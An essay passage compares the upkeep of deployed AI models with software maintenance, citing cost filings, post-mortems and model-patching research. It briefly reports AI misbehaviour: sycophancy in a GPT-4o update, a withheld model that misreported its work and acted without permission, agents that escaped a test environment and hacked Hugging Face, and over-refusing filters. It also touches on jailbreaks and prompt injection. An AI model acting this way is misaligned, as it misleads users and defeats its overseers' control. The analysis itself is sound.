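Anthropic published more recent accounts when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, put compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026 at $8.945 billion, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An amendment on 2 November added the third quarter, when the same expense reached $9.863 billion.

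The compute and infrastructure figure does not separate training from serving. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, the figure includes more than the cost of answering customers' requests, so it does not establish a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Anthropic's measure of "compute efficiency" has the same limitation because it compares revenue with the whole expense, which gave a ratio of 2.08 in the second quarter (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

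Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expresses the same trend as cost per dollar of revenue, which fell from $2.51 in early 2025 to $0.48 in the second quarter of 2026. The drop could mean that serving became cheaper or that R&D spending grew more slowly than sales, and the combined figure doesn't show which.

SemiAnalysis, using its own method, estimates Anthropic's gross margin on inference at 85 percent, and Palazzolo uses the same number in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If that margin held throughout the first half of 2026, serving customers cost about $2.4 billion, and the other $6.5 billion, or 73 percent of the compute expense, went to training, research and other uses. Anthropic's compute spending would then look more like development than operation. But 85 percent is far above the roughly 40 percent that Anthropic projected for its gross margin in December 2025.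 The business may have improved that much, or the two figures may count different things as serving. For example, a company can count the cost of free users as serving or as marketing.

Because the price of computing power varies, a company's spending on training or inference can rise sharply without a matching rise in the amount of work. According to the November amendment quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the main reason for the company's third-quarter loss was $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, at a much higher price than under its multi-year contracts. If a company rents expensive capacity mainly to meet a surge in demand from users, the after-release share of its costs rises for reasons unrelated to maintenance.

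None of the figures from the prospectus shows the cost of maintenance separately. To measure it, an AI company would have to record how much staff time and computing power went into changing models that were already in use. Software firms often do not know their own maintenance costs very accurately either, as the managers in Lientz and Swanson's survey admitted, but they did have a budget line for maintenance.

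### Whether each model repays its own development

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have argued that each of their models earns enough to repay its own development, and that their companies lose money because they are already paying for a bigger successor. For example, a model might cost $1 billion to develop and bring in $2 billion the next year, after running costs. If the company spends $5 billion on the next model in that same year, it reports a loss of $3 billion, even though the first model made a profit of $1 billion.

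Sevilla and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 probably did not repay its development in its time as the main model. It brought in about $6 billion and cost $4 billion in inference, which left $2 billion to cover $5 billion of R&D. Including GPT-5.2 and its first three months on the market raised gross profit to about $4 billion, but it also raised R&D to more than $7 billion. By their account, another three months might have been enough to break even, if R&D cost no more than this minimum. They do not conclude that GPT-5 was a bad investment, since revenue was growing fast and some of the research will be useful for later models.

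Anthropic's results for 2026 fit Altman and Amodei's view better. In the second quarter, the company made an operating profit of $974 million after expenses that included R&D on future models. If its R&D spending has grown over time, the models on sale that quarter cost less to develop than the ones it was working on, so revenue that covered the newer models' R&D was probably enough to repay the older models' R&D. In the third quarter, the company made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the loss includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Two quarters at one company do not settle the dispute, but they show that GPT-5's losses were not typical of every frontier model.

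Whether a model repays its development matters less for maintenance than for investors. Altman, Amodei and their critics at Epoch AI all say the large expense after a release is the next model.

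## The events that lead developers to change a released model

Premise 3, that the same kinds of events arise for deployed AI models as for software, mostly holds. Users report faults and ask for improvements, products go out of date, and developers respond. But most of the well-documented faults were in the software around the model, and when a complaint concerned the model itself, developers often fixed the problem only in the next model.

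The best evidence comes from post-mortems, in which companies explain what went wrong in an incident. They overrepresent corrective maintenance because companies rarely write at length about updates that went well.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since launching it in May 2024, mainly to change its personality and make it more helpful.

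Each update involved new post-training, in which OpenAI first trains the model on examples of good answers. It then has the model answer prompts, scores the answers with several reward signals, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, who sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

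The tests before release did not catch this. The update did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, but none of the tests for approving a release measured flattery. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, as one would expect if it flattered them. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update.

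OpenAI began the roll-out on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that something was wrong. Late that night they edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards, OpenAI started adding flattery tests to its release process and promised to block future releases over bad behaviour even when the metrics looked good.

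Willison (2025), a software developer, compared the report to a good post-mortem of an outage, except that it covered "an AI personality bug". The response looks much like emergency maintenance, with the edited prompt as the temporary fix. But OpenAI withdrew the update rather than repairing it, which presumably removed the fresher data as well as the flattery.

### Ordinary bugs in serving Claude

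In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's model Claude began to report worse answers. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three bugs in the infrastructure that serves the model, not to its weights.

From 5 August, the first bug wrongly sent about 0.8 percent of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made the problem much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. A user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

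The second bug was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. A model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picking one at random according to those probabilities. From 25 August, the servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word. Anthropic reversed the setting change on 2 September.

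The third bug was in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, and a workaround had been hiding it. Engineers added the workaround in December 2024, after noticing that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed to be the cause and removed the workaround. The compiler bug then sometimes caused a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens to give completely wrong results. Whether this happened could depend on unrelated factors, such as whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic went back to the old code on 4 September for one model and on 12 September for another, and it replaced the shortcut with an exact method.

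Anthropic took weeks to connect the complaints with these changes. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults appeared. The bugs also overlapped and had different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the problem as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

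### Post-mortems from 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic published a similar report about Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made the product worse:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long reasoning had made the program look frozen. Users complained that it now seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.
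- On 26 March, it released a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repeated itself. Engineers fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited most final answers to 100 words. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests included one with a 3 percent drop, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

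The models themselves did not cause the problems (Willison, 2026), but several customers said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks" (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI had a problem in the weights of its models, which mentioned goblins and gremlins too often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The main source was a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's answers but two thirds of the mentions of "goblin". In training, the reward for this personality tended to be higher for answers that mentioned such creatures, and the behavior had spread to answers without the Nerdy setting.

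OpenAI found the cause only after launching GPT-5.4. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and developed the same behavior, so OpenAI added an instruction against it to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent.

These reports describe eight faults:

| Fault | Where it was | First appeared | Reversed or fixed | Time |
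|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | Weights | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 5 days |
| Requests to the wrong servers | Serving machinery | 5 August 2025 | 4–16 September | 30–42 days |
| Stray characters | Serving machinery | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days |
| Wrong choice of tokens | Serving machinery | 25 August 2025 | 4–12 September | 10–18 days |
| Less reasoning by default | Product settings | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
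| Lost reasoning | Surrounding code | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| Limit on length | System prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |
| Goblins | Weights | November 2025 | Partly, in March 2026 | 4 months or more |

OpenAI ended the flattery sooner than Anthropic fixed any of its code bugs, although the flattery was a fault in the weights. It was easy to notice and had arrived with a single update, so OpenAI could restore the earlier checkpoint. The goblins had built up over several models, and OpenAI had no clean recent version to restore. How quickly a developer can fix a fault therefore seems to depend largely on whether it can trace the fault to a particular recent change.

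Seven of the eight faults began with a change the developer made to a product already in use. The exception, the goblins, came from training before release. Much of the corrective work therefore resulted from earlier maintenance, as often happens with software. Models left unchanged may also have many faults, but users notice a decline more easily than a weakness that was there from the start.

### Adaptive, perfective and preventive changes

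A typical adaptive event for ordinary software is the release of a new operating system. A new model has the same effect on the code around it, because the model is part of that code's environment. Before each release, Anthropic's staff adjust Claude Code to the model it will run on, since each model behaves slightly differently. They added the harmful limit on length during this work because the new model, Opus 4.7, tended to write too much.

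New laws can also require adaptive changes. Stan (2026) reports in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* that labelling AI-generated content became a legal duty in the European Union on 2 August 2026. A developer can probably meet much of this duty by changing the code around the model rather than its weights. OpenAI's use of more recent data in the GPT-4o update is a better example of an adaptive change to the weights, although the same update included several perfective changes.

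Perfective changes, which improve a product for its users, are easy to find. OpenAI's model release notes (OpenAI, 2026) list an update on 22 January that made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational with a new system prompt. Less than three weeks later, they list another update to the same model, for a "more measured and grounded" tone. Most of the updates to GPT-4o were probably perfective too. Such changes may be the largest part of maintenance for AI products, as they are for software, but nobody seems to have published a count.

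Preventive changes are harder to document because a fault that never causes trouble rarely gets a post-mortem. Anthropic's engineers suspected that the compiler bug also affected Sonnet 4, and in September 2025 they went back to the old code as a precaution, although they could not reproduce the bug in that model. This was preventive maintenance of the serving system, but clear cases involving a released model's weights are hard to find, perhaps because developers save such work for the next model.

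### Complaints about tone and values

Users can disagree about whether a model's tone needs fixing, whereas everyone agrees that a calendar app is wrong if it shows meetings an hour late. In August 2025, four months after OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, users complained that GPT-5 was too cold. OpenAI then made the model use phrases like "good question" more often, and said that internal tests showed no increase in flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reports that some users objected to this change as well.

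In its first post about the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that no single default could suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time. A maintainer who receives a complaint that the model is too cold therefore has to decide whether anything is wrong before working out a fix.

However, the contrast with software is one of degree. OpenAI's written standard for how its models should behave, the Model Spec, explicitly discourages sycophancy. GPT-4o's flattery was a fault by that standard, whereas the right amount of warmth is more a matter of taste. Software companies also get complaints about taste, for example after they redesign a menu, and they often respond by adding a setting. OpenAI did the same, and Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) describes how GPT-5.1 added several personality presets to those ChatGPT already had. But a preset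 for a model can involve training as well as a line in a settings file, and training for one of the older presets, Nerdy, produced the goblins.

Safety filters cause similar disputes, because a stricter filter blocks more harmless requests as well as harmful ones. *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts*, a September 2026 post on the blog The AI Downside, claimed that Google had tightened the filters in its Gemini app around 26 August. Users complained that the app now refused to help with fiction that mentioned blood, and one reported that it had treated a question about converting a document as a security risk. The app's rating in Google's app store reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars.

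The evidence for this is weak. The blog relies on app reviews and forum posts, and neither Google nor a major news outlet seems to have confirmed the change. The post also dates its most detailed source to 9 August in one place and 9 September in another, and the later date is a day after the post appeared. Users probably ran into more refusals, but we can't tell from their complaints alone whether Google changed a filter, changed the model or introduced a bug.

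### Attackers, ageing knowledge and rivals

Some people deliberately search for prompts, called jailbreaks, that get a model to do something its developer has forbidden. Software has attackers too, and the routine for dealing with them looks similar. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, describes checking that the model resists jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, and then attacking it with newer automated methods. Software teams also rerun old tests to check that earlier faults have not returned.

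Developers can instead strengthen safeguards when they launch a new model. In a post about preparing Astra for release, OpenAI states that it has strengthened its safeguards against cyberattacks "with each successive launch" since February 2026. These safeguards include refusal training and filters around the model. OpenAI may also adjust the filters between launches, but the improvements it describes are mostly tied to new models.

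A model's knowledge also becomes outdated while its weights stay the same. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Sol*, the model came out on 17 November 2026 with knowledge that ended on 1 June, so it was five and a half months out of date at release. A tax program also becomes outdated when rates change, but its maker knows which rates to replace. A model's knowledge covers so many subjects that some of it is always becoming outdated, so no single event prompts developers to update it. A web search tool can supply recent facts, which makes an update less urgent but does not change the weights.

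Competition can lead a software maker to change its existing product, but an AI developer is more likely to respond to a rival's release with a successor model. If a word processor loses customers because a rival has a better spelling checker, its maker can improve the spelling checker. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5 in general ability, and OpenAI's next main model, GPT-5.2, soon followed. A rival's release also makes faults lose a developer more business. Anthropic published its report on Claude Code on the day that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, so customers who were tired of the problems had a new alternative to try.

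### Events and release schedules

Developers also change their products according to their own plans. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6.2 in November 2026, OpenAI released at least nine numbered versions, or about one every two months. It announces many retirements in advance. On 29 January 2026, for example, it confirmed that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. Google likewise set 9 October 2026 as the date for changing which models people without a subscription could use, according to its *Changes to Gemini model access and limits*.

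Published records do not show how much of the change after release is planned and how much is a response to events. Release notes describe what changed more reliably than they explain why. The entries for 29 and 30 October in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) cover higher usage limits and a way to switch between accounts. Either could be a response to customers' requests or something the company had planned months earlier.

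A change can also result from both a schedule and an event. Microsoft has long released most of its Windows security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, with urgent ones in between. The schedule determines when a fix comes out, but Microsoft makes the fix because somebody found a fault. AI developers work in a similar way when they collect complaints for a planned release. OpenAI said GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on problems that benchmarks often miss.

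Events can also disrupt the schedule. In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking for permission. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The decision was part of development rather than maintenance because the public never had the model, although some headlines described it as halting a roll-out.

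An incident earlier that year led to changes in development too. AI agents made by OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which by September was OpenAI's most advanced public model, and on an unreleased model that the company has since deactivated. OpenAI also paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences, according to a news report by Seetharaman. Much of the known response concerned models that were not yet on the market, whereas a serious fault in a word processor would normally lead to a patch for that word processor.

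Premise 3 is therefore true, but it supports the conclusion about cost less strongly than it seems to. None of the post-mortems gives a cost, and several of the remedies were simple, such as restoring an old version or deleting a line from a prompt. Developers tend to leave more ambitious changes for the next model. After one of Microsoft's monthly updates, a customer still has the same Windows with a fault removed, whereas an OpenAI customer who complained about GPT-5.2 may have got the remedy in GPT-5.3. If GPT-5.3 counts as a successor rather than an update, the money OpenAI spent on it was a development cost.

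## Ways to change a model after release

When a released model has a fault, its developer can choose from about eight remedies, ranging from restoring an old version to replacing the model. Most of the quick, easily reversed remedies don't change the model's weights. Researchers have also tried making small changes to the weights, but these often damage the model when many are made, or are lost when the model is trained further. Premise 4, that developers can respond to events with limited, checkable changes to the same model, is therefore truer of the software around a model than of the model itself.

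*Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives a more optimistic assessment. It rates language models and traditional software as highly similar in maintainability, because programmers can modify and debug code, while developers can improve a model by fine-tuning it (training it further on a chosen set of examples), retraining it or adding data. Both can therefore be improved after release, but a patch should also leave everything else unchanged, and the methods differ greatly in how well they do that.

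### Restoring a checkpoint

A developer can restore an earlier checkpoint by loading the old weights onto its servers and sending users' requests to them. This needs no training, and the developer already knows how the old version behaves in use. OpenAI rolled back the flattering version of GPT-4o gradually, over about a day, to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

The developer can undo the change by switching back to an earlier checkpoint, but this does not fix a fault that every version has or help the model comply with a new law. It also removes every improvement made since that checkpoint. A programmer can often reverse one change to a program and keep the others, whereas OpenAI's update had combined several changes in a single set of weights.

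### Editing the system prompt

An employee edits the system prompt by rewriting the instructions, testing them and sending them to the servers. New requests then include the new wording. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's prompt to reduce the model's flattery. In the earlier version, the company had told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences, according to a comparison of the two versions that Willison (2025) published. An OpenAI employee called the new wording an "antidote", but the company later reported only that the edit had reduced much of the harm.

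An instruction can't give a model new abilities, the model may not follow it, and it can have unintended effects. The length limit made Claude Code worse in combination with other changes to the prompt, so testing that line alone might have missed the problem. Anthropic found it by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and rerunning a broad set of tests. The company now tests every change to Claude Code's system prompt this way, separately for each model, so an edit that takes minutes to write can take much longer to check.

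### Filters and routing

A developer can build a filter by writing rules or by training a small model on examples of acceptable and unacceptable text. The filter gives each message a score, and the surrounding code blocks messages above a threshold. When a new kind of misuse appears, the developer adds examples of it and retrains the filter without changing the main model. The developer can also switch the filter off. But a filter can only block an answer, not improve it, and lowering the threshold also blocks more harmless messages.

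A less drastic option is to route some messages to a different model, which leaves the default model unchanged. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that does this for messages on sensitive or emotional topics. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system decides message by message and that the switch is temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Developers often strengthen such safeguards in rounds. From May to August 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute looked for ways around OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each round, and the institute then tested them again. The two teams met about once a week. Much of this work took place before release, but the same process can continue afterwards.

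Developers may have to keep patching some faults indefinitely. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and an AI agent that reads the text follows them. OpenAI considers this problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams, Fortune (2025) reports. In late 2025, OpenAI issued a security update for the agent in its browser, Atlas, with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it. The update comes close to preventive maintenance of a model's weights, because OpenAI's own automated testing had found the attacks that prompted it. Unlike an ordinary security patch, which closes a particular hole, the update only made a whole class of attacks less likely to succeed.

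### A learned prefix as a patch

In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case that developers can patch a model. They imagine a vendor whose customers run a model with a known safety fault while the next major version is months away. The vendor sends the customers a small file, which they attach to the model without changing its weights.

A language model converts each token of its input into a list of numbers. The patch is 50 extra lists placed before the user's input. They work like a 50-token system prompt, except that training can set the numbers to any values, including ones that match no real word. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 uses 4,096 numbers per token, so the patch contains 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 numbers, or about 0.003 percent of the model's size.

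Arif and colleagues train the patch to make the faulty model behave like a safer reference model:

1. They set the 50 lists to the values for a short instruction to give safe responses. This works much better than starting from random numbers.
2. The reference model answers a set of prompts. Training adjusts the patch, but not the weights, to make the faulty model more likely to produce the same answers.
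3. They pair answers from the reference model with worse answers from the faulty model. For toxicity, they keep a pair only if a scoring program rates the reference model's answer at 0.5 or less and finds a gap of more than 0.3 between the two.
4. They train the patch further on these pairs, using a method called direct preference optimisation.

For a prompt *x* with a preferred answer *y*₁ and a rejected answer *y*₂, the last step minimises

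−log σ(β*r*), where *r* = log [*p*⁺(*y*₁|*x*) / *p*(*y*₁|*x*)] − log [*p*⁺(*y*₂|*x*) / *p*(*y*₂|*x*)].

Here *p* is the probability that the unpatched model gives an answer, and *p*⁺ is the probability with the patch. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls the strength of the preference. The quantity falls when the patch raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Training on the reference answers alone gave fluent text that was only slightly safer, while training on the pairs alone made the text safer but less fluent.

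They tested patches for three faults. For toxicity, the table gives the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic answer in 25 attempts. For gender bias, it gives the share of sentences with a gendered word such as "he". For harmful requests, it gives the share that received an unsafe answer.

| Fault and model | Unpatched | Written instruction only | Patched | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
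| Toxicity, Llama-2-7B | 99% | 83% | 12.5% | 47% |
| Toxicity, Llama-3-8B | 98% | 89% | 46% | 36% |
| Toxicity, Aya-23-8B | 97% | 90% | 12.5% | 17% |
| Gender bias, Llama-2-7B | 29% | 28% | 1% | 0% |
| Gender bias, Vicuna-7B | 31% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Gender bias, Vicuna-13B | 33% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, Gemma2-9B | 68% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, Mistral-7B | 70% | 57% | 0% | 0% |
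| Harmful requests, Llama-3-8B | 68% | 28% | 0% | 0% |

The patch did far better than a written instruction in every case. It sometimes beat the reference model on toxicity, probably because the training pairs used the least toxic of the reference model's 25 answers. Automated jailbreak attacks that always worked on the unpatched models never worked on the patched ones.

Some of these results are weaker than they look. The patched Vicuna-13B stopped using gendered words, but a measure of its underlying preference for male or female pronouns fell only from 0.45 to 0.43, while the reference model reached 0.14. In one published example, the patched Vicuna-7B describes a friend who likes grey and a friend who likes collecting in almost the same words. For harmful requests, Arif and colleagues first used extra training to make the models more compliant. They did not test whether the patched models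 also refused harmless requests, even though a model that refused everything would also score zero.

The toxicity patch lowered the two Llama models' scores on a broad general-knowledge exam by less than one percentage point, but Aya's score fell from 49.4 to 44.0 percent.

The patch took 1.7 GPU-hours to train and fits in a 4.71 MB file, compared with 96 GPU-hours and 13 GB for the reference model. But the patch can't be made without a reference model, so someone has to train both. Arif and colleagues compared the patch with LoRA, a common method that adds small trainable matrices inside the model's layers. LoRA reduced toxicity slightly more (73 percent against 69) but slowed the model down by 24 percent, against 2.5 percent for the patch.

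The most serious problem appeared when they patched one model several times. A toxicity patch lowered Llama-2's toxic rate from 100 to 43 percent, a smaller gain here than in the main test. Training the same patch to reduce gender bias as well raised the rate to 58 percent, and then training it on harmful requests raised it to 85. Adding a separate patch for each fault left the rate at 93 percent. Averaging the three patches left it at 99 percent and made the model slightly less safe on harmful requests than it was with no patch. Software patches sometimes conflict too, but a vendor would have to withdraw a third patch that nearly cancelled the first.

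All of the models had 7 to 13 billion parameters and came out in 2023 or 2024, so they are much smaller and older than today's frontier models. The method also needs a safer model to copy, which may be a bigger obstacle. This reference model can come from another family, and Llama-2 became less toxic with Aya as its reference than with its own detoxified version. But a frontier developer may have no safer model of similar ability, and if it has one, it can usually move its users to that model. A company that runs its model on its own servers gains little from the patch being a small file, and frequent releases leave less time for patches in between. The method seems most useful for customers who run their own copies of an open model.

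### Editing facts in the weights

Weight editing is an older attempt at a precise repair. ROME, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022, changes a single fact in three steps. It first disturbs the model's processing of a sentence about the subject, then restores one part at a time to find the layer where the fact comes back. Next, it treats a weight matrix in that layer as a lookup table that maps a pattern representing the subject to what the model has learned about it. Finally, it adjusts the matrix slightly to link the subject to the new answer, disturbing other entries as little as possible. MEMIT, from 2023, spreads thousands of such edits over several layers.

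For example, an edit might teach a model that the photographer Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola. The model should then also name Coppola when asked who Stern's spouse was, and its answers about unrelated subjects, such as London's clock tower, should not change. Editing suits facts of this kind, but it offers no obvious way to make a model warmer or less willing to help with a crime.

In early tests, model editing succeeded about 96 percent of the time. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that these tests had fed the model the correct answer word by word and cut off its output at the right length. When the model had to write the answer itself, six editing methods averaged 38.5 percent on Llama-2, with ROME at 58.5 percent. Some edited models gave the right name and then kept repeating it. After 1,000 edits in a row, models edited with ROME or MEMIT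 answered almost none of the questions correctly.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, offer an explanation. Any weight matrix *W* is a sum of simple parts,

*W* = Σ σᵢ*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ,

where each part turns an input pattern *v*ᵢ into an output pattern *u*ᵢ with strength σᵢ. In Llama 3, the strongest parts carry much of the model's general ability and are also the easiest to damage. Zhang and colleagues made 2,000 edits with MEMIT in 20 rounds. The model remained stable for about ten rounds, then deteriorated quickly as the edits distorted the strong parts, and had almost completely collapsed by the end.

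Their remedy is to write each edit in terms of the same patterns and delete everything that involves the *k* strongest, which leaves

Δ*W* = Σ αᵢⱼ*u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ, with *i* > *k* and *j* > *k*.

Here αᵢⱼ is the amount by which the edit links input pattern *j* to output pattern *i*. With this protection, MEMIT still scored 83 percent on one benchmark after 10,000 edits. In *HiEdit* (2026), a different method preserved general abilities through 20,000 edits, while with most other methods they declined sharply after 5,000. However, the limit on edits depends on the test. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), which also tests whether edited models follow instructions, a new method's score on Llama 3.1 dropped from 67 percent after 20 edits to 59 percent after 40.

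Edits also have to last through later training. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited models and then fine-tuned them on unrelated tasks in 254 configurations. Fine-tuning usually weakened the edits, and in one case their success rate fell from 93 to 50 percent. A developer that edits facts and also updates the model's behaviour would therefore have to check its edits after every update and repeat many of them. For most outdated facts, giving the model a web search tool is simpler than editing it.

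### Making a model forget

Sometimes a developer needs to remove something, such as personal data or dangerous knowledge. Retraining the model without the unwanted material would work but costs far too much, so unlearning methods try to approximate the result. A typical method adjusts the weights to minimise

*L* = *L*(forget) + λ*L*(retain).

The first term falls as the model gets worse at predicting the unwanted text, and the second rises if the model gets worse at predicting text it should keep. λ sets their relative weight.

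Knowledge removed by unlearning often comes back. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) made the model Yi-6B unlearn a set of research abstracts and code. One method lowered accuracy on this material from 79 to 71 percent, and one round of fine-tuning on the same material raised it to about 77 percent. This is a harsh test because it nearly reteaches the material, but fine-tuning on other text also restored some of the performance, more slowly. Handling many removal requests in a row could damage the model permanently. They found only one case in which forgetting seemed both lasting and limited to its target.

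*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) cites seven earlier studies in which a small amount of further training restored forgotten knowledge. It adds that lasting removal depends more on which weights a method changes than on how far it moves them.

By contrast, *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a method called JensUn that kept accuracy on the forgotten material at 3 percent after fine-tuning on other data, without making the model's answers noticeably worse. In a harder test, the researchers retrained the model on two of five forgotten topics, and after 1,000 training steps its accuracy on the other three had risen only to 15 percent. Lasting removal may therefore be possible, but a developer can't assume it.

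Outsiders cannot normally fine-tune a model whose weights the developer keeps private. But the developer's next update is also a form of fine-tuning, and might accidentally restore the removed knowledge. Xu and colleagues mention that storing the weights with fewer digits could also partly restore it. Companies routinely do this to save memory.

### Further post-training and replacement

Further post-training can change things that a filter cannot, such as how a model talks to someone in distress. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT's default model, which reduced undesired responses by 65 to 80 percent. An addendum to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card compares the 15 August version with the one launched seven weeks later, on 3 October, although work on the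 update may have started before 15 August. The update counts as maintenance because the model stayed in use under the same name.

The update made bad responses rarer but did not eliminate them. Post-training adjusts weights that the model uses for many purposes, so it can also unintentionally change other behaviour. The only reliable way to undo the update is to restore the old checkpoint.

Replacing the model can change everything about it, including its abilities, but this takes longer than the other methods, and the new model has new faults. Anthropic used further training, new instructions and changes to the product to make Opus 4.7 less wordy.

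### Which changes deserve the name patch

Developers can make a fix to the model by changing its weights, or a fix around the model by changing the input, the output or which model handles a request. Arif and colleagues' prefix is trained, but it is a fix around the model because customers can detach it and get the original model back.

Fixes around the model, such as filters, fit the definition of a patch better, since they are limited, easily removed changes to a released product. However, they leave the fault in the weights. In software terms, a filter is closer to a workaround, like the code that hid Anthropic's compiler bug until engineers removed that code. The remaining fault matters little to someone who uses a chatbot through its maker's website, as long as the filter works. It matters much more if the weights are public, because anyone can then run the model without the filter.

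Weight editing and unlearning are closer to what programmers call a repair, but neither is reliable enough yet to be called one. A post-training update is more like a new version of a program than a patch. "Patch" is a fair name for a new filter, a prompt edit or a learned prefix, as long as nobody takes it to mean that the model itself no longer has the fault.

These patches are also cheap to make. Testing them costs more, but a developer could issue a great many before their total cost approached that of training a frontier model. The expensive remedies are further post-training and replacement, and replacement counts as development. The times in the table are rough, and those for filters, weight edits and unlearning are guesses.

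| Change | Changes the weights? | Time to ship | How to undo it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a checkpoint | Yes, to an earlier state | About a day | Switch back | Loses later improvements |
| Editing the system prompt | No | Hours | Restore the old wording | Unexpected effects on other answers |
| Adding or retraining a filter | No | Days to weeks | Switch it off | Blocks harmless messages too |
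| Attaching a learned prefix | No | Hours to train, plus testing | Detach it | Later patches weaken earlier ones |
| Editing chosen weights | Yes | Minutes to hours, plus testing | Restore the old weights | Many edits can damage the model |
| Unlearning | Yes | Hours to days, plus testing | Restore the old weights | Knowledge often returns |
| Further post-training | Yes | Weeks | Restore the old checkpoint | Can change unrelated behaviour |
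| Replacement | Yes, all of them | Months | Keep the old model available | Brings new faults |

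## Further training treated as software maintenance

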